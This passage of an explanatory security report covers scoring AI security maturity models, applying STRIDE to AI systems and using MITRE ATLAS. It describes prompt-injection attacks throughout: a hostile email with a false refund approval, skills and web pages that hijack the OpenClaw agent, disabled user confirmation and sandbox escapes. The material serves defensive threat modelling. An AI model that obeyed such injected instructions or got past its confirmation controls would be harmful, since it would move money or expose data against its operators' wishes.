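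Suppose the insurer writes threat models for most of its systems, uses a standard method for most of them, and does nothing towards the third level. Its "Create & Promote" stream scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. It checks most of its threat models for completeness, updates a few, and again does nothing towards the third level, so "Measure & Improve" scores 1 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.25. The score for threat assessment is the mean of the two streams, about 1.6 out of 3.

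SecurityCareers.help describes a different calculation for AIMA. A firm reaches a level only if it answers "yes" to every question up to that level, and gets a "+" if it also meets some of the criteria for the next. The insurer would be at "1+" on that method. OWASP explained in version 1.5 of SAMM that firms would now get credit for all the related work in a practice, whereas earlier versions had held the base number at the highest completed level. OWASP also wanted to spare assessors awkward discussions about whether an honest answer was yes or no. The description from SecurityCareers.help resembles the older method, while the four graded answers that Meucci showed for AIMA resemble the current one. A firm comparing its AIMA result with another's should first check that both used the same method.

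Partial credit is fairer to firms that are halfway through a change, but it makes a score a less reliable guide to what a firm does. A firm that does only the first activity in a stream scores 1, and so does a firm that does only the third, although the second lacks the foundation that the levels are supposed to build on. The old method would have given the second firm 0. An answer of "most" also earns full credit, so an insurer with threat models for nine of its ten AI systems gets 1.0, even if the system without one is the support agent that handles money.

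Repeated averaging also reduces the weight of each practice. Threat assessment is one of three practices in AIMA's Design domain, and Design is one of eight domains. If AIMA averages upwards as SAMM does, threat assessment makes up one twenty-fourth of the total. Going from no threat modelling to the highest possible score would then raise the insurer's overall result by 0.125 out of 3.

OWASP SAMM's *Step 2*, a short guide to carrying out an assessment, advises assessors to document any judgement calls and to decide in advance whether to give partial credit. It recommends a detailed, evidence-based assessment only for those who need absolute certainty about the scores.

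### Questions that do not apply, and questions left blank

SAMM activities that a firm has no reason to do are hard to score. A firm that does not outsource development could mark itself fully mature in supplier security while doing nothing, or score itself zero for work it does not need. The OWASP SAMM project considers both unsatisfactory. It instead has firms set a target for each of the 90 activities according to their risks and measure their distance from those targets. The firm that does not outsource sets a low or zero target for supplier security, and the activity stops affecting the result. A firm that scores 1.2 out of 3 may therefore be meeting all its targets.

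The measure is called "percent to target". For each activity, the assessor subtracts the current score from the target, counting the gap as 0 if the firm has passed its target. The assessor then divides the sum of the gaps by the sum of the targets and subtracts the result from 1. In OWASP SAMM's example, a web development team's targets for one practice add up to 3.5 and its gaps add up to 2.25, so it is 36% of the way to its target.

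Suppose the insurer sets a target of 3 in each of its five domains. Its plain mean is 3.0, which meets the target. Percent to target doesn't count the extra points for threat modelling and for input and output controls, and permissions fall short by 2, so the result is 1 − 2/15, or 87%. This is better than the plain mean because it shows a shortfall, but 87% is still high for a firm whose agent can open every customer's file. The measure also depends on honest targets, since a firm could reach 100% by lowering its target for permissions to 1.

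OWASP SAMM has a second measure, "progress to date", which is the share of the distance from the first assessment to the target that a firm has covered. In the same example, the team improves two activities over three months, which raises its percent to target from 36% to 71% and puts its progress to date at about 56%. A manager could report whichever figure looks better, so a report should always name the measure it uses.

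Some tools leave unanswered questions out of the score. One is the AI Altitude Assessment, a free tool from a security vendor. JetStream Security's *How to score the AI Altitude Assessment* explains that each domain's score is the mean of its answered questions, expressed as a percentage, and that the overall score is the mean of the domain percentages with equal weights. This makes a half-finished assessment usable, but skipping a question with a low answer raises the score. If the insurer's five levels were five answers in one domain, they would average 3.0 out of 5, or 60%. If the insurer left the question on permissions blank, the other four would average 3.5, and the score would rise to 70%.

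*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* takes the opposite approach. Its lowest rating means that the assessors did not have enough access to judge. If this happens for even one subcategory, the stage and the whole system get a 1, so a supplier cannot gain by withholding records. But a secure system can also get a 1 because of missing paperwork, so readers need to know that the rating stands for an unknown. This is the safer rule for an outside assessment of a supplier. A firm privately assessing itself for the first time may be better off with JetStream's rule, provided that it reports how many questions it skipped.

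JetStream offsets some of this leniency with strict instructions for individual answers. Respondents should rate what is true now, choose the lower of two levels when in doubt, and score the worst case across the organisation. An insurer with one careful team and one careless team would therefore give itself the careless team's level. Because the method then averages the answers across questions, the final score can still hide a weak answer.

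### Levels without a total

The Cloud Security Alliance, by contrast, calls the levels in AISMM qualitative descriptions of what it commonly sees in practice. Its instructions are to find the current level in each of the twelve categories, set a target for each, and then plan the work. No step combines the twelve levels into a total. The insurer might get Level 1 in identity and access management and Level 3 in incident response, and its security chief would have to explain both to the board.

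AISMM has only one to three indicators for each level, too few to support much arithmetic. If a level has two indicators and the insurer meets one, a score would have to count that as half a level. The Alliance notes that some Level 4 capabilities in one category depend on Level 3 in another, but it offers these dependencies as guidance for ordering the work and does not enforce them.

The Alliance suggests that many enterprises target Level 3 to Level 4 across the foundational and structural categories, and Level 4 or 5 in a few categories that matter most to their use of AI. Smaller organisations and those new to AI may start with a target of Level 2 to Level 3. The Alliance also recommends setting targets with deadlines, such as reaching Level 4 in security monitoring within 12 months.

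Without a total, firms are harder to compare, and a chief executive may skip a page of twelve levels. But separate levels are better for deciding what to fix, because no choice of weights could hide the insurer's low level for permissions.

### What a threshold is for

The simplest use of a threshold is to assign a label. JetStream divides its percentage scale into five equal bands called Foundational, Emerging, Established, Mature and Leading. The insurer's 60% is exactly on the line between Established and Mature, so one slightly more generous answer would make it Mature. Such labels are useful for summarising a programme, but they are a poor basis for a decision because two firms on either side of a line may be almost identical.

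A threshold can also be a target, as in SAMM and AISMM. Cochran extends the SANS targets to Stage 5 for organisations that want to be known for their AI security. A target commits a firm to future work, but missing it has no automatic consequence.

The strictest use of a score is to decide whether a system may be deployed. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent technical report, proposes scoring an enterprise agent from Level 0 to Level 4 on 12 dimensions, such as identity and authority, tool safety and human oversight. The possible outcomes are to approve the agent, restrict it, have it repaired, reject it or continue monitoring it. An agent needs Level 3 or 4 on the high-risk dimensions before it goes into production, and a high average cannot compensate for falling short on one of them. The requirement depends on the possible harm, so an agent that only answers common questions needs lighter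 evidence than one that can pay refunds. The insurer's agent would fail on authority because it uses a single powerful account. A sensible decision would be to remove its refund tool until the insurer has narrowed the account, while letting it continue to answer questions. The framework is only one author's proposal.

No law, insurer or buyer appears to require a minimum level on the SANS model, AISMM or AIMA. The Alliance says AISMM is a set of guidelines, not a mandate. *New SANS Framework Helps Organizations Assess AI Security Readiness* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for water utilities, presents the SANS model as a way for its members to assess themselves. JetStream says most regulators consider a practice "present" once it is documented and communicated, which is the middle level of JetStream's scale, but it names no regulator.

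Outside parties want the evidence behind a level. The SANS Institute says its model should help firms under scrutiny from regulators, customers or partners to produce evidence that will stand up to an audit. The cyber insurers mentioned earlier ask about individual safeguards, and Meucci's advice to prefer suppliers with an AIMA certificate sets no minimum score. Private contracts could still set a minimum level, though outsiders would seldom see it. A buyer that wants to set one should name the model and its version, the unit the assessor must examine and the lowest acceptable level in each domain that matters. The insurer would already meet a contract that asked only for "an average of 3".

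## How does STRIDE find threats to an AI system?

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat that an analyst checks against each part of a system. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg set it out in *The Threats To Our Products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), published in an internal Microsoft journal on 1 April 1999. They recommended that every product team use the list at the design stage. Adam Shostack, in *20 Years of STRIDE*, calls the article revolutionary because it was the first to structure the process of finding threats. He contrasts it with a paper on smart cards from about the same time, for which he and Bruce Schneier, both experts, thought hard about the threats and reported their results. Readers of Kohnfelder and Garg could use the list to look for threats in a product that no expert had examined.

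Kohnfelder and Garg distinguish a threat (something harmful that could happen) from a vulnerability (a weakness that makes it possible). An attack is what an intruder does to exploit the weakness. For the insurer's support agent, the threat is that a stranger obtains a refund. The vulnerability is that the model reads the customer's words and the insurer's instructions as one text, and the attack is sending an email with a false approval in its last line. STRIDE deals with threats, so a team can use it before anyone has written the software.

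Each STRIDE category covers threats that violate a property a secure system should have. The examples below come from *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), which Shostack used to teach Microsoft's developers.

| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | Posing as microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code | Altering a packet as it crosses a network |
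| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone who may not see it | Publishing a list of customers |
| Denial of service | Availability | Making a service slow or unusable | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining abilities without permission | A limited user becoming an administrator |

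### From a diagram to a list of threats

Microsoft used to ask its teams to brainstorm about threats, and Shostack reports that the work went much better with some structure. That structure starts with a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the diagram's four kinds of element: external entities such as customers, processes that act on data, data stores, and the data flows between them. The analyst also marks the trust boundaries.

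In "STRIDE per element", the analyst takes one element at a time and considers whether someone could spoof it, tamper with it, and so on through the six categories. The method pairs each kind of element with the categories that usually matter for it. For a data store, for example, the analyst asks whether information could be disclosed. If so, the team must choose a control. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) gives access policies and encryption as examples. The team continues until it has dealt with every category for every element. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*, says non-experts can use the procedure.

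STRIDE produces a list of threats with a control beside each, in no order of importance. Microsoft had a companion rating system called DREAD, but it fell out of favour because its scores were subjective, according to *TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat-modelling methods and proposes a new one.

A finished list doesn't prove that a system is secure either. *Threat Modeling*, an article in Microsoft's developer magazine, notes that components that resist spoofing separately may not resist it when combined. Threats often appear only when systems are joined, because joining them breaks an assumption behind one of them. The insurer's payment system would be an example if its designers assumed that only trained clerks would send it requests.

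### The insurer's agent, element by element

In the insurer's diagram, the customer is an external entity and the incoming email is a data flow. The model and the refund tool are processes, and the document store and the logs are data stores. Trust boundaries run between the customer and the agent, between the agent and the payment system, and between the insurer and the company that hosts the model. Beside the flow to the refund tool, the team has to write which account the agent uses. The agent uses a login that the insurer created for its support staff, who still use it every day.

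The team then checks each element of the diagram against the six categories. These are nine of the threats they find this way.

| Element | Category | What could go wrong | Control to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Spoofing | A stranger writes in a policyholder's name and asks for a refund | Confirmation through the contact details on file |
| Incoming email | Tampering | A line in the email overrides the instructions the model should follow | A guardrail that looks for text addressed to the agent |
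| Model | Denial of service | Someone sends thousands of long attachments and uses up the agent's capacity | Limits on the size and number of emails |
| Model | Elevation of privilege | A customer who may only send email gets the agent to act with staff powers | Limits on the agent's access that do not depend on the model |
| Document store | Information disclosure | The agent finds another customer's file and quotes it in a reply | Searches restricted to the policy in question |
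| Document store | Tampering | Someone edits the refund rules that the agent reads | Few people with permission to edit, and a record of changes |
| Refund tool | Spoofing | An employee or another program uses the login to pose as the agent | A separate login for the agent |
| Logs | Repudiation | An employee who sent an improper refund blames the agent, and the log cannot settle it | A separate login, and a link from each refund to the email behind it |
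| Logs | Information disclosure | Copies of emails expose bank details to everyone who can read the logs | Masking of personal data |

The staff login causes three of these threats. It lets an employee pose as the agent, leaves the insurer unable to prove who sent a refund, and gives a successful attacker access to everything the support staff can reach. A team that looked only at the model would probably have found the hostile email and added a guardrail without addressing the login.

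Kohnfelder and Garg described a similar problem in 1999. A server that carries out a client's request should act with the client's permissions. If the programmer forgets this, the client can access whatever the server can. The support agent similarly gives anyone who writes to it access to whatever it can access, except that the request arrives in ordinary English.

The result depends heavily on the diagram. If the team had drawn one arrow from "agent" to "refunds" without naming the account, they might have answered the repudiation question with "we have logs". *TRACE* lists this dependence among the method's known weaknesses, along with the number of threats STRIDE produces on larger systems. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues examined a business system that processes customers' emails and writes market reports. It has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Asking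 six questions about each element would make 276 in total, although the method's pairing of elements with categories removes some of them.

### Adapting STRIDE to machine learning

The insurer rents a finished model, but a firm that trains its own must also protect the training data. Microsoft's guidance for such firms, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), tells analysts to assume that an attacker has already compromised the training data and its supplier, and to ask "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" It also tells teams to identify any way the model could harm customers, and every outside source of data or models.

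Marshall and colleagues then list attacks on machine learning, many with a "traditional parallel" from ordinary security. In a perturbation attack, for example, an attacker makes small changes to an input so that the model misclassifies it. If the attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives, the parallel is remote elevation of privilege and the severity is critical. An attack that only needs the model to be wrong is compared to a temporary denial of service and rated one step less severe. Recovering private training data by querying the model counts as information disclosure, but working out whether a particular person's record was in that data counts as a privacy problem, which a different team would handle.

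In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack generally welcomed the guidance but disagreed with how it classified perturbation. A companion Microsoft document gave the example of an X-ray image with added noise and stated that the attack needed no special privileges. Shostack sketched the hospital's system and pointed out that the attacker would need permission to put the altered image back into the clinical store. He called the attack tampering, so two sets of experienced analysts had put it in different categories. His sketch also revealed a control that was missing from the written description, the permissions on the image store.

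*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) redefines the six security properties that STRIDE threats violate so that they apply to machine learning. Availability, for instance, means that a model gives useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise. The analyst starts with the things a machine-learning project uses and produces, such as raw data, labelled data and the model's predictions. For each one, the analyst describes how it can fail, decides which properties the failure would damage, and identifies the matching STRIDE threats.

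One trial applied STRIDE to a solar energy company's system for predicting equipment failures from sensor readings. The training data needed integrity and authenticity, so the relevant threats were tampering and spoofing. An attacker could tamper with the data by adding false readings or by changing the labels on real ones. Cards at the power stations signed each reading, so the analyst could rule out false readings. The company added the labels later, on its own platform, where the signatures gave no protection, so the analysis focused on the labelling step. In 2022 Mauri and Damiani extended the method from data to trained models and other products of the pipeline.

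Both adaptations are now mainly of historical interest because they were written for models that classify and predict. Mauri and Damiani define authorisation as allowing only authorised parties to give the model inputs and receive its outputs. An insurer that invites the public to email its agent cannot meet that definition, which also doesn't help it decide what a genuine customer's email may cause the agent to do. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) also criticises Mauri and Damiani's method because analysts must do the mapping by hand and because the method was tested on a single case without outside users.

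### Frameworks for language models and agents

A newer framework, also called *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), reinterprets the categories for generative AI. For example, elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", in which an attacker gets a model past its safety rules. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot that read customers' emails, much like the insurer's agent, with 50 hostile prompts run three times each. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the text of each email, the rate fell to 15%. The drop is evidence for these two controls in one test system, but weaker evidence for the framework, because nobody analysed the same chatbot without it.

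*ASTRIDE* (2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents. It also automates the analysis with models that read system diagrams.

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in February 2025, replaces STRIDE's categories with seven layers: the underlying model, data operations, the agent's software framework, deployment infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and services. At each layer, the analyst considers a list of typical threats, such as poisoned memory under data operations.

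*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, uses a travel-booking agent to show when the layers are worth the effort. If the agent only looks up approved suppliers for an employee, STRIDE is enough, because replacing the agent with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats. Once the agent also reads policy documents and contacts airlines, a supplier could plant text that makes it prefer that supplier's flights or tells it to skip the approval step. The insurer's agent is more like this second version, since it reads strangers' text and moves money.

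*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, argues that STRIDE cannot follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. The insurer's table does lack a row for the agent's memory of earlier emails, but the team could add that memory to the diagram as another data store and ask the usual questions about it. Planning is harder to draw because the agent chooses its next step as it goes, so the arrows can change from one email to the next.

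### Objections and replies

Prompt injection is the usual example of a threat that fits STRIDE badly, because it falls into several categories at once. The false refund approval poses as a manager's decision (spoofing), changes what the model treats as its instructions (tampering) and gives a customer the powers of staff (elevation of privilege). A similar email could ask for another customer's file, which would be information disclosure.

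Defenders of STRIDE can reply that its categories exist to help people find threats, so it doesn't matter if a team finds the same threat three times. Kohnfelder and Garg expected the categories to overlap, noting for example that spoofing can lead to elevation of privilege. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, assigns each risk one or more categories.

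The category still matters when the team chooses a control. A team that files the email under tampering may think of digital signatures, which prove that nobody altered a message in transit. The hostile email would pass that check because it arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it. Filing it under elevation of privilege is more useful here because the team then considers what the agent can do. A team should therefore look for controls under every category that fits.

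A more basic difficulty, according to Bishop Fox, is that STRIDE assumes each element has a fixed role, while an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. One part of the system may trust an agent that another part should treat as a possibly hostile outsider. MAESTRO only partly solves this classification problem. In Bishop Fox's own example, an agent with too much access appears under security and compliance in one place and under deployment infrastructure in another.

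One remedy is to draw the agent more than once. In the insurer's diagram, the agent could be a process where it reads email and an external entity where it contacts the payment system. The team would then have to ask how the payment system verifies who is calling. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations start their analysis by treating their own agents as insider threats.

Shostack wrote in 2020 that he would not expect a STRIDE analysis to discover perturbation attacks unless the analysts had special training. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) similarly warns that ordinary security practice is likely to overlook or mishandle threats specific to applications built on language models. For example, an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection can look at an arrow marked "customer email", ask whether anyone could tamper with it, and answer that the connection is encrypted, without considering that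 the email itself could contain instructions to the model.

Shostack also thought that better diagrams would help. He suggested restating Microsoft's question about training on user-supplied data as an instruction to include the training data in the diagram. Von der Assen and colleagues tested ThreatFinderAI, a tool built on a similar idea. It has symbols for AI components such as training data and prompts, and it suggests threats for each symbol from existing catalogues. Four experts first analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and found 44 threats. Seven people without security knowledge then analysed the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist who knew little about AI, had identified all the relevant threats.

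This is encouraging evidence for added prompts, but it doesn't show how much STRIDE itself can be repaired. Participants chose from the tool's catalogue of 96 threats, which included all 44 that the experts had found, and nobody analysed the platform with plain STRIDE for comparison. The case for diagrams is also less certain than Shostack's example suggests. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite earlier research in which written descriptions of a system were sometimes more useful than diagrams for checking whether a STRIDE analysis was complete.

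### Measured comparisons

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, compared STRIDE and MAESTRO on the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google design that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They first used MAESTRO to compile a catalogue of 48 threats. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to write a STRIDE analysis from a system description, once for each of five ways of deploying the protocol. It produced 124 threats. A different language model compared these with the catalogue, and the researchers checked every match.

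| Kind of threat | Found in full | Found in part | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation: the agent pays for something the user did not intend | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Authority spoofing: an action appears to come from the wrong party | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Supply chain: the system trusts bad software or a false partner | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| State binding: a valid approval is reused or loses its link to the transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
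| Accountability: records do not show who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE-GPT at least partly identified two-thirds of the threats in the catalogue. It did best on authority spoofing, which is close to STRIDE's spoofing category. Its weak result on accountability is surprising because STRIDE also has a category for repudiation. It missed four of the ten threats in semantic manipulation, the group that includes prompt injection.

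The design favours MAESTRO because the catalogue was the standard, so STRIDE could at best equal it, although all 124 of STRIDE-GPT's threats did match something in the catalogue. The comparison is also between a catalogue compiled by researchers and single runs of an automated tool, with no human analyst using STRIDE. Two outside annotators confirmed that the 16 threats STRIDE-GPT missed were valid and separate, but the researchers did not recheck those misses against its output. On the other hand, both analyses used the same description of the protocol's life cycle, which may have raised the agreement between them.

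Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods on the small German company's email-processing system mentioned above. They checked the results against OWASP's list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, nine of which applied. A STRIDE-based framework for AI services covered three of the nine: disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning of data or models, and excessive use of computing resources. It missed prompt injection, even though the system reads email from outside. The other two methods, ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn (which is organised around attacks on data, models and inputs), covered the same three risks and also found prompt injection in all four processes examined.

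None of the three methods identified excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving an AI system more power or independence than it needs. This is the insurer's worst weakness, and its team found it by asking an ordinary access-control question about the account behind the refund tool. The study covers one system, and the researchers themselves judged which findings matched which OWASP risks, so it cannot show which method is best. But it suggests that adding AI attacks to a method is not enough if analysts neglect what the AI can access.

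Some analysts combine STRIDE with a catalogue of known attacks. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds on a STRIDE-per-element analysis of a healthcare assistant and adds entries from OWASP's list and MITRE ATLAS. It sorts the threats into ordinary attacks on the platform, attacks on the model, and manipulation through conversation, then assigns them to eight security boundaries in the system. With this combination, an analyst who had never heard of prompt injection would find it in the catalogue, and would still have to check each login and data store.

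## How does MITRE ATLAS describe attacks on AI?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, and one of those that analysts combine with STRIDE. It starts from attacks that researchers or criminals have shown to work and sorts them by the attacker's goal, whereas STRIDE starts from a diagram of the firm's own system.

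According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE and Microsoft started the catalogue in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. It is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks.

### The parts of the catalogue

A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as getting in or stealing data. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower form of a technique. For example, the tactic Execution includes the technique LLM (large language model) Prompt Injection. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the public website, divides this technique into three sub-techniques. In direct injection, the attacker types the hostile text to the model as its user. In indirect injection, the model reads the text from another source, such as a web page or a database. In triggered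 injection, an event in the victim's environment activates the hostile text.

MITRE defines mitigations as "security concepts and classes of technologies" that can stop an attack from succeeding. Each is a general measure, such as restricting an agent's tools when it handles untrusted data, and each firm has to work out how to apply it to its own software. A case study records one attack as a series of techniques. In one that is close to the insurer's situation, researchers from Cato Networks carried out a prompt injection in June 2025 through Jira Service Management, a help-desk product. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the catalogue's data, lists it as an exercise, meaning no criminal was involved.

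ATLAS has 16 tactics, and 14 of them link to an equivalent in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, in which an attacker gains some way to use or inspect the model, and AI Attack Staging, in which an attacker prepares the attack, for instance by training a copy of the model to practise on. Many techniques also link to ATT&CK, including phishing and the use of stolen accounts. MITRE built its tool for annotating the ATLAS matrix from the ATT&CK version, so a security team that already works with ATT&CK has little new to learn. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends assessing ATLAS as a complement to ATT&CK, because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise.

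ATT&CK is much larger than ATLAS. The October 2026 edition of MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone. The two catalogues can also become inconsistent. ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026, but ATLAS still had it as a single tactic in July. A firm that reports against both has to reconcile them by hand.

Published descriptions of ATLAS differ on whether its tactics include Lateral Movement (moving from one compromised system to others) and Command and Control (sending orders to compromised systems). Version 2026.07 includes both. MITRE dates Command and Control to April 2024 and Lateral Movement to October 2025, so a page written in the summer of 2025 could correctly leave out Lateral Movement.

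### One entry in full

AI Agent Tool Invocation is the technique that matters most for the insurer, because it covers an attacker getting the support agent to use its refund tool. The identifier, description, dates and maturity below come from MITRE's July 2026 file, and the tactics and mitigation come from PromptRiskDB.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0053 |
| Tactics | Execution; Privilege Escalation |
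| Description | An attacker with access to an agent uses the agent's tools, including tools that ordinary users cannot reach |
| Applies to | Agentic AI |
| Maturity | Demonstrated |
| A listed mitigation | AML.M0028, AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration |
| Created and last changed | 25 October 2023; 31 July 2026 |

The entry's identifier is more stable than its name. Until September 2025 the entry was called "LLM Plugin Compromise", so a firm that records only names may lose track of what it has covered. The entry itself cites no publications, so a reader who wants to know why its maturity is "demonstrated" has to read the case studies, such as the attacks on OpenClaw described below.

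AML.M0028 recommends that a tool inherit its access controls from either the user or the agent that calls it. If the insurer's refund tool inherited the customer's permissions, a hostile email would achieve nothing, because customers can't issue refunds, but if it inherited the agent's permissions, the email could trigger any action the shared staff login allows. An assessor who only checks that the mitigation is "in place" could credit the insurer for the second arrangement.

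### Technique maturity

In September 2025 MITRE added a field for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three values:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Running up a victim's AI bill with pointless requests is feasible, for example, while stealing data through an agent's own tools is realized.

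The maturity field is useful because ATLAS has close to 180 techniques and sub-techniques, and few security teams can deal with them all at once. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter on the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by maturity, so defenders can separate mature threats from emerging ones. A sensible firm would start with the realized techniques that apply to its systems.

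Sorting by maturity alone can mislead, though, because the field records whether anyone has used a technique, not how exposed a particular firm is. Anyone with an email account can try prompt injection on the insurer, whatever the technique's maturity label.

The labels can also be out of date. MITRE rates deepfake-assisted phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted person's voice or face, as "feasible", although the same entry describes extensive criminal campaigns and cites a reported $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup. Under MITRE's definition, the label should be "realized".

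The label also depends on how an analyst classifies the attack. The hostile email to the insurer could count as direct injection, since the customer is in a sense the agent's user, or as indirect injection, since the text arrives through a mailbox. It could also count as triggered injection, because an incoming email starts the agent. MITRE rates direct injection as realized and the other two as demonstrated, so two analysts who agree on the facts could give the same email different priorities.

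### Growth since autumn 2025

Secondary pages give conflicting totals for ATLAS, mostly because they describe different releases. The launch figures below come from MITRE (2021), and the September 2025 figures come from MITRE's update page. The November 2025 figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which attributes them to MITRE's changelog. The August 2026 figures come from Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), which attributes them to MITRE.

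| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 |

A copy of MITRE's May 2026 file, in AICSR's *mitre atlas*, also has 16 tactics and 101 techniques. The July release added at least one sub-technique, so the last figure in the table may be slightly low. Version citations should use the form "2026.07", because the 6.0.0 in the same file is the version of its format.

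Most of the recent additions concern AI agents. In September 2025 MITRE added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. They include finding out what tools and data an agent has, altering its memory so that later sessions follow the attacker's wishes, changing its configuration, stealing passwords from it, and sending data out through its tools.

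Zenity contributed to five more in the first update of 2026. One is AI Agent Clickbait, in which a web page lures an AI browser into clicking something or copying malicious code. Another, AI Service API, covers attackers who hide their communications in ordinary traffic to an AI provider. It was inspired by SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API for command and control. By July MITRE had also added techniques for poisoning agent tools, prompting an agent to waste its owner's money, and changing the template that assembles a model's input.

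Some of this growth came from a programme at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which began in 2024 with members including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Cunningham and Dotter credit it with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations, more than 20 case studies and the move to monthly releases. The numbers show how much attention agents are getting from the people who write entries, not how many attacks have occurred. If a firm mapped its defences in September 2025, its map now lacks dozens of entries, many of them about agents.

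### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that connects to a user's applications and can act on the user's behalf without constant supervision. Users extend it with "skills", small add-on packages they download from a public registry. In a report dated 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped four security cases involving OpenClaw to ATLAS.

On 25 January a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The researcher could read passwords for connected applications in the configuration file, and could gain full control of the agent's container by typing requests into the chat window.

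In the following day's case, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill and showed that it could run any code on the user's system. They also exploited flaws in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

On 1 February a researcher reported that one click on a crafted link could take over the user's computer. The linked page connected to the agent's local gateway and changed its settings, so an attacker could turn off user confirmation of actions and then run commands outside the agent's sandbox.

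Two days later, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could carry a prompt injection that imitated OpenClaw's control markers. The agent ran a script that planted instructions in its future system prompts. From then on, the attacker could send it commands from a remote server.

MITRE found three recurring kinds of technique in these cases: direct and indirect prompt injection, AI agent tool invocation, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques" because a defender who blocks one of them interferes with several attacks at once. This is a strong argument for describing attacks in a common vocabulary, since the four cases began in different ways (an open control panel, a download, a link and a web page) and their overlap is hard to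 see otherwise.

Blocking a chokepoint may still be difficult. MITRE listed mitigations for prompt injection, mainly guardrails and limits on tools when the agent handles untrusted data. It marked mitigations for changes to the agent's configuration, malicious links and sandbox escapes as "Still Under Investigation".

MITRE concluded that the most dangerous attacks on such agents may exploit trust, configuration and autonomy more than low-level bugs. The cases mostly support this, although the one-click attack did depend on a software flaw on the public list of vulnerabilities. Four cases in ten days, all from researchers and all on one product, are too little evidence to establish how often criminals use these techniques. MITRE treats maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, which is a reasonable stopgap without better figures. It also reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw"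 while stating that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere, so probably only the product's particular weaknesses are new.

### From a hostile email to a refund

The same vocabulary can describe an attack on the insurer. The table follows the false refund approval through the support agent. The mapping is illustrative, and another analyst might choose slightly different techniques.

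| Tactic | Technique | What happens at the insurer | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Active Scanning | A stranger sends an ordinary question and judges from the reply that an agent handles the mailbox | Realized |
| Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting | The stranger writes a false approval and rewords it to get past likely defences | Realized |
| Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | The email arrives in the support mailbox | Demonstrated |
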